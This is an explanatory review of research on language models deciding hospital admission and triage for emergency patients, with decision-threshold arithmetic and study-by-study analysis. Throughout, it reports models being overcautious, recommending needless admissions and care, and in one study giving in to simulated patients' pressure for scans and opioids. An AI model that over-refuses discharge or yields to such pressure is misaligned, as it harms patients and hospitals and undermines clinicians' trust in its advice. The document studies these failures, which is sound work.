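A patient's history might help a model more than another blood test would. A low oxygen reading is less alarming if earlier notes show that it has been low for years. *ER-Reason* (Mehandru, Garg and colleagues, 2025) is a test built from longer records at the University of California, San Francisco, which also ran the first large test of GPT-4-turbo. It covers 3,984 emergency visits by 3,437 adults between March 2022 and March 2024, with 25,174 clinical notes.

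*ER-REASON* (Molina, Mehandru and colleagues, 2026) included only visits that came with a discharge summary from an earlier hospital encounter, so its patients were probably sicker than usual. Doctors admitted about 58% of them, compared with 24% in the realistic sample from the GPT-4-turbo test.

The first version of the paper gives the clearest evidence of over-admission. The researchers tested four older models and let each one choose which of the patient's earlier notes to read alongside the account of the current visit. OpenAI's o3-mini, a model trained to reason before it answers, was the most accurate at 63%, followed by GPT-4o at 59%, GPT-3.5 at 57% and Llama 3.2 3B, a small Meta model, at 42%. Admitting every patient would have scored about 58%, if the admission rate matched that of the full dataset.

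o3-mini predicted discharge for about 15% of visits, while doctors sent home 37% of patients. Even if every one of those predictions was correct, it recognised only about two in five of the patients who went home. GPT-4-turbo had done about as well with just one note per patient. The patients differ too much for a close comparison, but access to earlier records clearly did not remove the problem.

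The paper also reports that o3-mini overestimated admissions by about 37%. This must be a relative increase, from roughly 58% of patients to 79%, because with an increase of 37 percentage points, its predicted admissions and discharges would total more than 100%. In the terms used for the earlier studies, o3-mini predicted about 1.4 admissions for each actual one, which is a large excess in a group where the ratio cannot exceed 1.7.

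o3-mini was prompted for the "most likely" disposition, so it was forecasting what doctors would do. Asking for a forecast instead of a recommendation may reduce over-admission, but o3-mini still over-admitted patients here.

Emergency notes may themselves make a model more likely to admit. Molina and colleagues describe how emergency doctors work "worst-first", ruling out life-threatening conditions before considering milder ones. In an example from the first version of *ER-Reason*, a physician lists possible reasons why a man with cancer fainted. The list begins with an ordinary faint, perhaps set off by a tug on his urinary catheter, and includes a disturbed heart rhythm, a clot in the lung and fluid pressing on the heart. A doctor reads such a list as conditions to check, but a model might give the dangerous ones too much weight even after tests have made them unlikely. A longer record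 would contain more of these dangerous conditions. Neither version of the paper tests this.

### Newer models with the diagnosis supplied

For the May 2026 revision of their paper, Mehandru and colleagues tested eight models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash Thinking and DeepSeek-R1. Each model received the diagnosis and the emergency doctor's note, cut off before the disposition. Supplying the diagnosis removes one good reason for caution, because a model given the diagnosis of a strained muscle for a patient with chest pain no longer has to allow for a heart attack.

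Accuracy ranged from 57.5% to 71.5%. The weakest model was no better than a rule that admits everyone, and the strongest beat that rule by about 13 percentage points. But these scores do not show whether the models admitted too many patients or too few. The ten possible answers included observation, transfer to another facility and leaving against medical advice, so a model that chose observation for an admitted patient would be marked wrong without having over-admitted anyone.

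A separate comparison comes closer to showing the direction. It includes patients with urgent triage ratings whom doctors admitted and patients with less urgent ratings whom doctors discharged.

| | Urgent patients whom doctors admitted | Less urgent patients whom doctors discharged |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 87.4% correct | 37.0% correct |
| GPT-5.2 Thinking | 80.3% correct | 51.7% correct |

The paper's text gives the second figure for GPT-5.2 Thinking as 50.14%.

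In this comparison, "correct" means more than choosing the right disposition, so the gap between the columns may not show the strong over-admission it appears to. According to the caption, the model also had to get the diagnosis right, but the text refers to the triage rating instead. The caption cannot mean the diagnosis categories scored elsewhere in the paper, because GPT-5.2 got about 1,723 of those right but is credited here with about 2,354 cases in which both answers were correct. If the triage rating had to be right, a model could agree that a patient should go home and still be marked wrong for rating that patient too urgent.

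This could matter a lot, because models often misjudge how urgent these patients are. In the first version of the paper, o3-mini placed no patients in the two least urgent categories. It put 74% of patients in the middle category, where 55% belonged. Such errors would lower the scores for less urgent patients no matter how well a model chose their dispositions.

The comparison also leaves out 434 patients who had urgent triage ratings but went home. A cautious model seems most likely to over-admit these patients, such as someone who arrives struggling to breathe and recovers after an hour of treatment. Leaving them out could make over-admission look smaller than it is, while requiring a second correct answer could make it look larger. The 37.0% is therefore not GPT-5.2's specificity, which could be higher or lower.

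### More reasoning about the same record

The two versions of GPT-5.2 had the same information, but the Thinking version scored about 15 points higher on the less urgent discharged patients and 7 points lower on the urgent admitted ones. Its errors were more evenly balanced, so part of the apparent lean towards admission depends on how a model processes the record rather than on how much of it the model is given. The second requirement affects this comparison too, since the Thinking version may simply have been better at the other things an answer had to get right.

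However, reasoning does not reliably reduce over-admission. o3-mini, which also reasons before it answers, over-admitted heavily. In the earlier San Francisco test, asking GPT-4-turbo to think step by step slightly raised its admissions.

Mehandru and colleagues also tried step-back prompting, which tells the model to describe the case in terms of general clinical principles before it decides. For an 80-year-old who has fainted, the model might first describe how doctors assess fainting in older people. Step-back prompting lowered disposition accuracy for all eight models, possibly because general principles draw attention to what could be wrong with a type of patient, while the case for discharge often rests on details of the individual case, such as a normal ECG or a clear trigger for the faint. The drop in accuracy does not show whether the additional errors were admissions.

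The revised paper also tests how models respond to new evidence. Emergency physicians wrote 194 cases from real visits, each with several possible diagnoses and a series of findings. After each finding, the model rates how much it changes the likelihood of each diagnosis, from −2 (much less likely) to +2 (much more likely). A normal ECG, for instance, should make a heart attack less likely. A model that reacts strongly to worrying findings and weakly to reassuring ones would recommend admission more often as the record grew, as GPT-4o did for the respiratory patients.

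Doctors also interpret findings differently. Two emergency physicians who independently scored the same cases gave identical scores only 52.6% of the time, and a third settled their disagreements. Fuller information therefore would not make even two experts agree completely, let alone a model and a doctor.

Some models may handle added detail better than others. *ER-Reason* and the respiratory study used real records, but *The Role of Large Language Models in Emergency Care* (2026) gave five models 12 simulated cases in four stages of increasing detail. Physicians rated the answers for accuracy, safety and relevance. GPT-5's ratings held steady or improved as detail increased, while GPT-4's and Llama 3.1's fell the most.

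When the five models rated urgency, only Claude 3.5 overtriaged, and it did so only at first, before it had more information. The other four undertriaged. Claude's change is the only sign in these studies that more information made a model less cautious, but it comes from a dozen invented cases and concerns how urgently patients needed care, not whether they should be admitted.

### Information from the patient

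Even the long records in *ER-Reason* leave out much of what doctors weigh. Molina and colleagues excluded social work notes to protect patients' privacy, and they acknowledge in the first version of the paper that the test does not account for free beds, staffing or hospital rules. Missing information can push a model towards discharge as well as admission. Most of the social factors on the Seattle hospital's form, such as homelessness, are reasons to admit, so a model without that information should admit fewer of those patients. Other details would support a discharge, such as a daughter who can stay the night, a clinic appointment the next morning, or a patient who understands when to come back.

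A model could learn some of these details by talking to the patient. Saban, Ben Haim and colleagues (2026), in *ChatGPT-4 versus emergency physicians for walk-in ED patients*, tried this with 32 adults who walked into an emergency department between January and April 2024. After the emergency team's first assessment, while waiting for test results and decisions, the patients gave ChatGPT-4 their medical history themselves. A physician not involved in their care entered the clinical details from their files. ChatGPT-4 then suggested diagnoses, tests and a disposition. An emergency expert compared its assessment with the treating doctors' without knowing which was which. The patients received their usual care throughout.

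In 21.2% of cases, the conversations gave ChatGPT-4 details of the patient's history that the emergency doctor had not recorded. Its diagnoses agreed moderately well with the final ones, with a kappa of 0.54, where 0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. There were so few patients that the true kappa could plausibly be anywhere from 0.24 to 0.90.

ChatGPT-4 still recommended more tests and admissions than the treating doctors did. Walk-in patients are useful for this question because they are generally less ill than patients who arrive by ambulance, and far more typical of an emergency department than the respiratory patients in Türkiye.

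OwnYourAI, a company that sells AI services, summarizes the study in *ChatGPT-4 vs. Emergency Physicians* (2026) and reports a kappa of only 0.027 for agreement on disposition, which is close to chance. It also says that in half of cases, ChatGPT-4 suggested admission and the doctor chose discharge. If "cases" means all the patients, that would be 16 of the 32. A marketing page is weak evidence for exact figures, but these are consistent with the study's own conclusion. If accurate, they would also mean that ChatGPT-4 was much better at diagnosing patients than at choosing their disposition.

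Saban and colleagues did not test ChatGPT-4 on the same patients without the interview, so the interview may have reduced its admissions, increased them or made no difference. An interview can reveal reasons to admit a patient, such as a forgotten heart condition, or reasons to discharge one, such as a daughter who can help. The researchers also followed the patients for 30 days to record any unplanned care, but 32 people are too few to show whether the additional admissions would have prevented harm.

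## The argument for erring toward admission

In San Francisco, GPT-4-turbo with the plain prompt missed only one of the patients whom doctors admitted, while the resident missed 87. Someone who worries mainly about missed illness could therefore prefer the model, despite its many over-admissions. The argument for that preference has two premises and a conclusion:

1. Sending home a patient with a serious illness is far worse than admitting a patient who could have gone home.
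2. A model that reads a short record can seldom be sure that a patient has no serious illness.
3. The model should therefore recommend admission even when serious illness is fairly unlikely.

Srirag and colleagues support the first premise with an extreme case, arguing that undertriaging a patient bound for intensive care has far greater consequences than overtriaging one bound for a ward. Yamin, Kelly and colleagues (2026), in *High-Stakes Decisions with Language Models*, point out that hospital protocols for stroke, sepsis and acute heart problems already accept false alarms deliberately to miss fewer emergencies. On uncertainty, *Reasoning in Real World Clinical Care* (2026) argues that the answer to worry about in triage is the plausible, confident one that closes a case before anyone has ruled out the dangerous possibility.

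The conclusion gives no guidance until "fairly unlikely" has a number, and decision theory supplies one.

### Deriving the threshold

Let p be the probability that a patient needs admission. Let C_FN be the total harm from not admitting a patient who needs it (a false negative), and C_FP the total harm from admitting one who does not (a false positive). Harm here includes suffering, risk and financial cost.

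Sending the patient home is a mistake with probability p, so its expected cost is p × C_FN. Admitting the patient is a mistake with probability 1 − p, so its expected cost is (1 − p) × C_FP. Admission is the better choice when

p × C_FN > (1 − p) × C_FP

which rearranges to

p > C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN)

The right-hand side is the decision threshold, which depends only on the cost ratio, C_FN divided by C_FP. If a missed case is 10 times as bad as an unneeded admission, the threshold is 1/(1 + 10), or 1 in 11. For 11 patients who each have a 1 in 11 chance of needing admission, sending everyone home misses one case on average, which is as bad as 10 unneeded admissions. Admitting everyone causes 10 unneeded admissions on average, so the two choices are equally bad. A cost ratio of 1 gives a threshold of 50%, a ratio of 5 gives 17%, and a ratio of 100 gives 1%.

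Stephen Pauker and Jerome Kassirer introduced this reasoning to medicine in 1975 for deciding whether to treat a patient whose diagnosis is uncertain. In *The threshold model revisited*, Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues (2018) write the threshold as 1/(1 + B/H), where B is the net benefit of treating someone who has the disease and H is the net harm of treating someone who does not. For admission, B is C_FN and H is C_FP. *Should Malaria Treatment Be Guided by a Point of Care Rapid Test?* also extends the idea beyond treatment, to decisions such as referring a patient to a higher level of care.

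### What each extra patient costs in San Francisco

The counts that Williams and colleagues published for 1,000 visits show how much over-admission rose with each increase in caution. Each row of the table below compares a more cautious policy with a less cautious one. A "caught" patient is one whom the treating doctors admitted.

| Change in policy | Extra patients caught | Extra over-admissions | Over-admissions per extra patient caught |
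|---|---|---|---|
| From sending everyone home to following the resident | 151 | 79 | 0.5 |
| From the resident to GPT-4-turbo with its best prompt | 81 | 338 | 4.2 |
| From GPT-4-turbo's best prompt to its plain prompt | 5 | 151 | 30 |
| From GPT-4-turbo's plain prompt to admitting everyone | 1 | 194 | 194 |

A change is worth making if the number in the last column is lower than the cost ratio. At a ratio of 10, replacing the resident's decisions with GPT-4-turbo's best-prompt answers would be worthwhile, since it adds 4.2 over-admissions for each extra patient caught. Switching from the best prompt to the plain prompt would not be worthwhile, because it catches five more patients but adds about 30 over-admissions for each.

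Comparing the resident directly with the plain prompt hides this difference. The plain prompt catches 86 more patients for 489 more over-admissions, or about 5.7 each, which looks acceptable at a ratio of 10. But the best prompt already provides nearly all of that benefit, so the average can justify more caution than the resident's without justifying the step from the best prompt to the plain one.

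The figure of 30 is based on only five patients, but the balanced sample of 10,000 visits gives nearly the same result. In that sample, the plain prompt caught 97 more patients than the best prompt and over-admitted 853 more. Adjusted to the hospital's usual mix of patients, that is about 28 over-admissions for each extra patient caught.

The case for preferring the model to the resident is weaker than 4.2 makes it look, because a doctor's decision to admit does not prove that discharge would have been a disaster. If discharging any of the 238 patients whom doctors admitted counted as 10 times as bad as an unneeded stay, admitting all 1,000 patients would be better than following the resident. Admitting everyone would mean 762 over-admissions, for a total harm of 762, while the resident's 87 misses and 79 over-admissions would total 949. No hospital would accept that conclusion, which suggests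 that a weight of 10 is too high for the average admitted patient, even if it is right or too low for a missed heart attack.

GPT-4-turbo's best prompt recommends 419 more admissions than the resident. At a ratio of 10, the threshold is 1 in 11, so at least 38 or so of these would have to be patients for whom discharge would have been a serious mistake. Doctors admitted 81 of the 419, so nearly half of the 81 would have to fit that description. This is possible, but nobody has checked. The plain prompt adds another 156 admissions, of which about 14 would have to be necessary. Doctors admitted only 5 of the 156. If about 2% of the rest also needed a bed, as Armstrong and colleagues' Ontario data suggest, the total would be about 8, still short of 14.

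Djulbegovic and colleagues identify a related error. When doctors define an illness by the outcome that treatment is meant to prevent, the usual formula counts that outcome twice, once in the probability of illness and again in the harm of not treating it. "Needs admission" often has this problem because it can mean "will get worse at home". Under their alternative, treatment is worthwhile when the risk of the bad outcome without treatment exceeds the harm of treatment divided by the share of bad outcomes that treatment prevents. The less a hospital stay reduces the risk, the higher the risk must be to justify admission. Suppose a stay seriously harms 1% of patients and prevents half of the serious events that would have happened at home. Admission is then worthwhile when the risk of such an event at home is above 2%. If the stay prevents only a tenth of them, the risk must be above 10%.

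### What the two costs leave out

A hospital stay carries medical risks, so C_FP includes harm to the patient as well as money. The argument leaves out this harm by counting waste as the only drawback of admission. In discussing their own results, Williams and colleagues note that excessive investigation and treatment may hurt patients. They also say the best balance of sensitivity and specificity is unclear and probably differs from task to task.

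An unneeded admission can harm other people too. *Dynamic Prediction of Emergency Department Admissions Using Explainable Artificial Intelligence* links crowding in emergency departments to longer waits and more medical errors, and poor disposition decisions to bed shortages. The formula applies to one patient at a time and treats the harm from an unneeded admission, C_FP, as constant however many there are. In a nearly full hospital, that harm grows with each admission. If crowding doubles C_FP, a cost ratio of 10 becomes 5 and the threshold rises from 1 in 11 to 1 in 6. A hospital with beds for a quarter of its emergency patients could not follow advice to admit 80% of them, whatever the cost ratio. It would need to know which patients need the beds most, which an unqualified "admit" for 80% of them does not show.

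The choice between admission and discharge also leaves out the options in between. In *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980), Pauker and Kassirer extended their method from one threshold to two. The doctor should withhold treatment below the lower threshold and treat without more tests above the upper one. Between the two, the doctor should test and base the decision on the result.

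Observation can serve as the test. Suppose, as before, that an unneeded admission carries a loss of 1 and a missed case a loss of 10. Suppose also that a short observation stay carries a loss of 0.3 and identifies nine out of ten patients who need admission. Its expected loss is then 0.3 + p, because one in ten of the patients who need admission still goes home, at a loss of 10. With these invented figures, discharge is best below a probability of about 3%, admission is best above 35%, and observation is best in between. At the original threshold of 1 in 11, where admission and discharge seemed equally good, observation is better than both, with an expected loss of about 0.4 compared with about 0.9 for each of them.

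Early follow-up instead makes a wrong discharge less dangerous. If a telephone call the next morning would bring back half of the wrongly discharged patients in time to treat them without lasting harm, C_FN falls by half and the threshold again rises from 1 in 11 to 1 in 6. Follow-up helps most with illnesses that develop slowly and give warning, and does little for a patient whose heart may stop during the night.

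For that reason, no single weighting of missed against unnecessary admissions can suit every complaint. *Piloting a new method to estimate action thresholds in medicine* contrasts malaria, which a doctor may treat even when it is not very probable because it can kill quickly, with a suspicious lung lesion, for which the doctor wants near certainty before starting chemotherapy. *Decision-making in the diagnosis of tuberculous meningitis* adds that the threshold depends on how ill the patient is and on how the doctor and an informed patient weigh the risks, and that it shifts as the patient improves or deteriorates. A model that still recommends admission after a patient has responded to treatment may be using a threshold that was appropriate only before the treatment.

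Yamin and colleagues argue that no single weighting of the two errors is correct for everyone, because a crowded city department, a remote clinic, an anxious parent at midnight and a public health payer could all reasonably weigh them differently. For example, a remote clinic may have good reason to keep a patient who lives three hours away, even if a city hospital would send the same patient home with a clinic appointment.

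### A cautious model as a second check

Defenders of caution can accept these points and still reply that the model only gives advice. A doctor can ignore an unnecessary recommendation to admit, but a patient sent home with a missed illness may not come back in time.

Evidence from other settings gives some reason to doubt that doctors would filter out the bad advice. *Reasoning in Real World Clinical Care* describes a language model that advised clinicians in 16 primary care clinics in Kenya. The model gave actively harmful recommendations in 7.8% of encounters, and clinicians fully or partly adopted them in 59% of those cases, although follow-up found no resulting harm to patients. Most of the bad advice concerned unsuitable medication or omitted an important possible diagnosis, so the 59% figure is weak evidence of how often doctors would follow needless advice to admit. The finding can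 also support either side of the argument, because doctors who do not reliably notice a model's mistakes are exposed both to false reassurance, which endangers patients, and to false alarms, which fill beds unnecessarily.

A better reply is to give the cautious model a narrower job. The doctor decides first, and the model reviews only the patients who are about to go home. When it recommends admission, the doctor takes a second look, so a false alarm leads to a few minutes of extra work instead of a night in hospital. Suppose a missed admission is 10 times as bad as an unneeded one, and an unneeded admission is 100 times as bad as an unneeded second look. A missed admission is then 1,000 times as bad as an unneeded second look, and a second look is worthwhile even for a patient with a 1 in 1,000 chance of needing admission, provided that it would catch the mistake.

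The San Francisco counts give a rough idea of the workload. The resident chose discharge for 770 patients, including 87 whom the treating doctors had admitted. GPT-4-turbo with its best prompt missed only 6 admitted patients, so it would have flagged at least 81 of the 87. It would also have flagged between 338 and 417 of the other 683 discharges. The resident would have had to reconsider more than half of all discharges, and the treating doctors had admitted between one in six and one in five of the flagged patients.

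A much smaller share of the model's flags would have been right for the treating doctors, who knew more than the resident. The model would have flagged 417 of the 762 patients they sent home. If about 16 of the 762 needed a bed, at most one flag in 26 would have been right. Each flag might still be worth a few minutes, but a doctor who has dismissed 25 in a row may not read the next one carefully. The model would be more useful if it flagged only the few discharges it rated riskiest, which requires ranking patients as well as erring toward admission.

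### Why models lean toward admission

The threshold argument could justify a model that estimates risk, weighs the two errors and admits at a low probability, but it doesn't show that models over-admit for this reason. In *Misaligned Clinical Risk Classification and Cost Asymmetry in Open-Weight Large Language Models*, Liu, Ding and colleagues (2026) tested whether four older models, two sizes each of Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3.1, can weigh errors this way. They gave the models the records of 768 women and asked whether each woman's risk of diabetes was high or low. The prompts stated how many times worse a missed case was than a false alarm, or the reverse, using 11 ratios and three phrasings.

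The models' internal activity carried enough information to rank the women by risk about as well as conventional statistical methods, with an AUROC of about 0.83, and to identify which error the prompt had described as worse. But the models seldom combined the two correctly. Only 2 of the 12 model-phrasing pairs passed both tests of whether answers moved in the right direction as the costs grew. More often, a larger number moved the answers the same way regardless of which error it described. Yamin and colleagues found that newer models do shift in the right direction when a prompt states a cost ratio, but that when the prompt states none, the ratios implied by their answers vary widely. Over-admission is therefore weak evidence that a model has deliberately chosen safety.

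A popular explanation is that training rewards safe-sounding answers. Developers commonly train chatbots on judgements of which answers are better, including which are safer. In *Sense and Sensitivity* (Gourabathina, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), most of the five models tested recommended unnecessary care more often than physicians did on written cases. The researchers suggest that developers optimise models for general helpfulness and harmlessness rather than for clinical trade-offs. *Position* (2025), an essay on health advice from chatbots, calls the result "over-alignment" and argues that too much caution can harm people, especially those with anxiety or obsessive-compulsive disorder.

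*Safety-Preserving Medical LLM Fine-Tuning via Bilevel Data Selection* (2026) gives an example of such training material. It describes instructing a model to rewrite medical answers so that they are "safe, cautious, professional, and helpful", and it lists failing to advise urgent care when necessary as unsafe behaviour. A model trained on many such answers could plausibly learn to send people to hospital too readily. However, none of these works compares one model's admission decisions before and after safety training. The explanation also fits some results badly. GPT-4-turbo was not especially cautious about antibiotics, and GPT-5 Instant, a later model from the same company, admitted too few patients in Thessaloniki.

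Cautionary medical writing may have a similar effect. Textbooks and case reports give more attention to the heart attack that looked like indigestion than to the patient who went home and was fine. Mehandru and colleagues suggest that models may be better suited to emergency medicine's "worst-first" reasoning than to recognising patients who can leave. The nearest evidence comes from *SycoEval-EM* (2026), in which simulated patients pressed models for treatment. The models gave in to 44.0% of requests for CT scans but only 27.2% of requests for opioid painkillers. The paper offers a possible explanation, which is that the training text describes addiction and overdose vividly, while the harms of an unnecessary scan are delayed and harder to see. The harms of an unneeded hospital stay are also hard to see, so the same reasoning would predict over-admission. But the experiment did not test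 whether training text caused the difference between the two kinds of request.

Williams and colleagues raise the possibility that missing social context contributes to over-admission, since the notes leave out much of what doctors weigh besides the illness. It is unlikely to be the main cause, because the resident recommended far fewer admissions from the same notes. None of these studies tested its separate effect by adding only social information to a model's prompt.

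The wording of the question is an explanation with better experimental support, because GPT-4-turbo recommended fewer admissions when the prompt was stricter. The word "should" may also contribute. In the San Francisco study, the plain prompt asked whether the patient "should be admitted" but whether the patient "requires" a scan or antibiotics, and GPT-4-turbo's excess was by far the largest for admission. That may be a coincidence, since no one has tested both words on the same patients. The word "should" did not mislead the resident, and o3-mini over-admitted even when the researchers asked for a forecast.

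The answer format can also affect a model's accuracy. In *Where Do Apparent LLM Clinical Triage Failures Arise?*, Fraile Navarro, Como and colleagues (2026) gave three small models 60 written triage cases and asked them either to pick a lettered option or to reply freely, keeping the patient descriptions identical. Replying freely made Gemma 3 4B about 17 percentage points more accurate but made the larger Gemma 3 12B 10 points less accurate. While the models processed a case, their internal activity contained equally detectable information under both formats about whether it was an emergency, but this information was weaker at the point where they chose a letter. Some errors may therefore arise when a model converts its assessment into one of the permitted answers. The study measured accuracy on urgency, so it does not show whether a forced choice produces over-admission. The order of the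 options seems to matter little, since Williams and colleagues reversed it for 200 patients and got largely similar results.

**Lack of the local base rate** would explain why GPT-4-turbo, unlike the resident, did not adjust to the mix of patients. Mount Sinai's *AI Spotlight Leveraging Generative AI to Predict ER Admissions* provides an indirect test. GPT-4 reached 83.1% accuracy and an AUROC of 0.874 when researchers gave it examples of earlier patients together with probabilities from conventional prediction models. But those additions contain far more than the base rate, and neither figure shows whether the remaining errors were over-admissions. A direct test would add only one sentence to the prompt, stating that the hospital admits about 24% of its emergency patients. Even if that helped, the missing base rate could not be the whole explanation, because GPT-4-turbo was not given the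 hospital's rates for scans or antibiotics either, and its totals for both were much closer to the doctors'.

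## Experiments with written cases: when models are too cautious and when they miss emergencies

Hospital records make it hard to tell why a model over-admits, because the treating doctors knew things that the notes left out and researchers cannot rerun a visit with one detail changed. Written cases, also called vignettes, avoid both problems. A researcher describes a patient in a paragraph or two, and physicians agree on the right answer beforehand. The researcher can then change one thing at a time, such as the wording of the question.

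Most of these experiments are about whether a person at home should go to an emergency department, not whether a patient already there needs a bed. A needless trip usually takes hours, while a needless admission can take days, so the two decisions need different thresholds and an error rate for one is a poor guide to the other. A person who wrongly stays at home has also had no examination or tests, unlike a patient whom a doctor wrongly discharges. In both settings, though, a model has to estimate how ill someone is and then make a choice based on that estimate, and written cases let researchers study those two steps separately.

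### ChatGPT Health and two emergencies

OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a version of its chatbot for health questions, in January 2026. Within days, Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues had collected 960 answers from it for *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (2026). According to their records, it ran on GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model, with reasoning switched on.

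The researchers wrote 30 scenarios in two versions, one with only symptoms and history, and one that added vital signs, examination findings or laboratory results. They made 16 variants of each version by changing the patient's race, the patient's gender, whether a remark played down the symptoms, and whether the patient faced an obstacle to care, such as a lack of insurance. ChatGPT Health had to choose one of four levels of urgency. Three physicians had already used medical guidelines to decide the correct level. In half of the cases they accepted either of two neighbouring levels. The table covers the other half, which had a single correct level.

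| Correct level | Answers | Correct | Too urgent | Not urgent enough |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monitor at home | 128 | 35.2% | 64.8% | |
| See a doctor within weeks | 128 | 93.0% | 0.8% | 6.2% |
| See a doctor within 24–48 hours | 160 | 76.9% | 21.9% | 1.2% |
| Go to the emergency department now | 64 | 48.4% | | 51.6% |

The 64.8% in the top row describes a milder error than the over-admission in San Francisco. Yamin and colleagues reanalysed the same answers and found that ChatGPT Health sent about 10% of non-emergency cases, or about 51 of 512, to the emergency department. At least 50 of those patients did need to see a doctor, only less urgently. ChatGPT Health therefore sent hardly any of the home-care patients to hospital, and its usual error with them was to advise seeing a doctor when they could have waited at home.

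ChatGPT Health overtriaged 95.3% of these patients when given only their symptoms and history, and 34.4% when also given measurements and test results. More results had the opposite effect on GPT-4o in Türkiye, but those patients' results were mostly abnormal, whereas people who can safely stay at home mostly have normal ones.

Normal laboratory results can also mislead a model. One of the emergencies was early diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood caused by a lack of insulin. ChatGPT Health sent the patient to the emergency department in all 16 variants that gave only symptoms and history, but in only 11 of the 16 that included laboratory results. Those results showed the acid build-up, yet in one of the five misses ChatGPT Health described the patient's normal potassium and creatinine as reassuring.

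The 64 emergency answers in the bottom row come from two scenarios, this one and an asthma attack. The asthma scenario accounts for 28 of the 33 misses. The asthma patient had been wheezing for 12 hours despite using a rescue inhaler four times. ChatGPT Health often noted that the patient could still speak in full sentences, then advised seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours. Mount Sinai's *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* (2026), a press release from the researchers' institution, describes an answer in which ChatGPT Health identified early signs of respiratory failure but still advised waiting.

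Ramaswamy and colleagues also tested four textbook emergencies: a stroke, a severe allergic reaction, meningitis and a tear in the aorta. ChatGPT Health missed none of them in 128 answers. Including these cases lowers its miss rate for emergencies from the widely reported 52% to 17% (33 of 192 answers). The 52% figure therefore mostly reflects answers about one asthma attack, and 16 rewritings of a case are much weaker evidence than 16 different cases.

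### How much of the failure came from the answer format

An OpenAI spokesperson told Pulse, a magazine for British GPs, that the study did not reflect how people typically use ChatGPT Health. The prompt did resemble an exam, since the model had to answer with a single letter, rely only on the message, and make a choice even where it would normally ask a question first.

Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, tested whether that format caused the misses. In their first experiment, five newer models assessed 17 scenarios the researchers had produced themselves. For an asthma attack, GPT-5.2 chose emergency care in 4 of 25 attempts when it had to pick a letter and in all 25 when it could reply freely. Gemini 3.1 Pro went from 0 to 25. Two Claude models chose emergency care every time in both formats. In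 an early version of the paper, the researchers concluded that natural conversation restores the models' performance, but they no longer make that general claim because a second experiment gave a different result.

The second experiment used the 60 original cases and six models. The researchers kept the medical facts constant and varied the style of the message and the form of the answer.

| Message | Form of answer | Correct, all 60 cases | Emergency answers rated not urgent enough |
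|---|---|---|---|
| Original prompt | Letter | 81.8% | 16.7% |
| Original wording, exam instructions removed | Free reply | 80.6% | 35.4% |
| Rewritten as a patient might put it | Free reply | 78.7% | 50.0% |
| Rewritten as a patient might put it | Letter | 84.4% | 20.8% |

Free replies now did worse, and much worse on the emergency cases. Two language models assigned each free reply to one of the four levels, and every emergency reply they marked as not urgent enough was placed just one level too low, at seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours. The replies to the symptom-only cases typically told the patient to be seen the same day. For possible ketoacidosis, they added that the patient should go to the emergency department if a ketone test was high or unavailable. Across all 60 cases, about 60% of free replies made the next step depend on something the patient still had to check or report,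 and a scale with four fixed levels cannot record such a conditional plan.

Some of the recorded undertriage also reflects disagreement among physicians about the reference standard. The physician who reviewed a sample of replies rated 20 of 23 as safe and disagreed with the original view that the asthma patient needed an emergency department at once.

The reply casts doubt on the 52% figure but does not show that ChatGPT Health handles emergencies well, since the researchers could not test it in their region, where it was unavailable. Their own emergency rates are based on the same four texts. Each format also produced a new answer, so the experiment cannot fully separate changes in the advice from changes in how the judges scored it. In their related work on small open models, described earlier, the letter format improved some models' results and worsened another's, so removing it would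 not reliably fix either kind of error.

Fraile Navarro and colleagues also tried instructing the models to consider how serious a condition was separately from how soon the patient needed care. With this instruction, GPT-5.3 Instant reached 90.0% accuracy, the highest in the paper, but Gemini 3.1 Pro fell to 66.7%. Each result comes from a single run. Separating seriousness from urgency could matter for admission decisions too, because a broken ankle is a serious injury that does not always require a hospital stay.

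### Separating the estimate from the decision

An unsafe recommendation can arise in two ways. The model may fail to recognise that the patient is in danger, or it may estimate the danger well and set the threshold for action too high. Over-admission has the same two possible sources, with the threshold too low. Yamin and colleagues designed a procedure to tell them apart and applied it to the ChatGPT Health cases:

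1. They gave a model the case and asked only for the probability that the patient needed emergency care now.
2. In a separate query, they gave the same case and asked for a yes or no on going to the emergency department.
3. They compared the two sets of answers to find the probability at which the model switched from no to yes, and converted this threshold into a cost ratio.
4. They repeated the second step with a cost ratio stated in the prompt, and checked whether the model's decisions moved to match it.

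Suppose a model answers yes for nearly every patient it gave a probability above 20%, and no for nearly everyone else. It is acting as though a missed emergency were four times as bad as a needless visit, because the threshold formula then gives 1/(1 + 4), or 20%. Real answers don't switch so sharply at one probability, so the researchers fitted a statistical curve to find the most likely switching point. A single threshold for each model generally reproduced between 80% and 100% of its decisions.

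The study tested six models, each at three levels of reasoning, for a total of 18 configurations. Two models came from OpenAI (GPT-5-mini and GPT-5.4), two from Anthropic (Claude Fable 5 and Claude Sonnet 5) and two from DeepSeek (the Pro and Flash versions of V4). The main analysis used 576 cases, of which 64 were the asthma and ketoacidosis emergencies. It left out 384 cases in which the physicians had accepted either going to the emergency department or seeing a doctor within two days.

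The models ranked the cases well, with AUROCs between 0.95 and 0.99 for the four configurations in the main comparison. With no cost ratio in the prompt, the newer models caught 94% to 100% of the emergencies and sent 12% to 28% of the other patients to the emergency department. ChatGPT Health had caught 48% of the emergencies and sent about 10% of the other patients. At 28%, a model would make about 143 needless referrals in this set, more than two for every emergency caught. The newer models were cautious by default, though far less so than GPT-4-turbo was in San Francisco, where it recommended admission for 75% of the patients whom doctors sent home.

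The inferred cost ratios show the same pattern. Across all 1,248 cases, the models' defaults ranged from moderately to strongly weighted against missing an emergency. These defaults differed between models and changed when the same model reasoned for longer. A hospital that switches to a new version or reasoning setting may therefore get a different threshold without choosing it.

An inferred ratio measures how two of a model's answers relate to each other, and most of these models gave poorly calibrated probabilities, so the ratio is not a value that the model holds. Suppose a model answers yes whenever its stated probability is at least 10%, which implies a ratio of 9. If half of the patients it assigns a 10% probability turn out to need emergency care, the model is in practice treating the two errors as equally bad.

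### Stating the cost ratio in the prompt

In the last step, the prompt listed a penalty for missing an emergency and another for a needless visit, and told the model to minimise the expected penalty. The seven ratios of the first penalty to the second ranged from 1:100 to 100:1.

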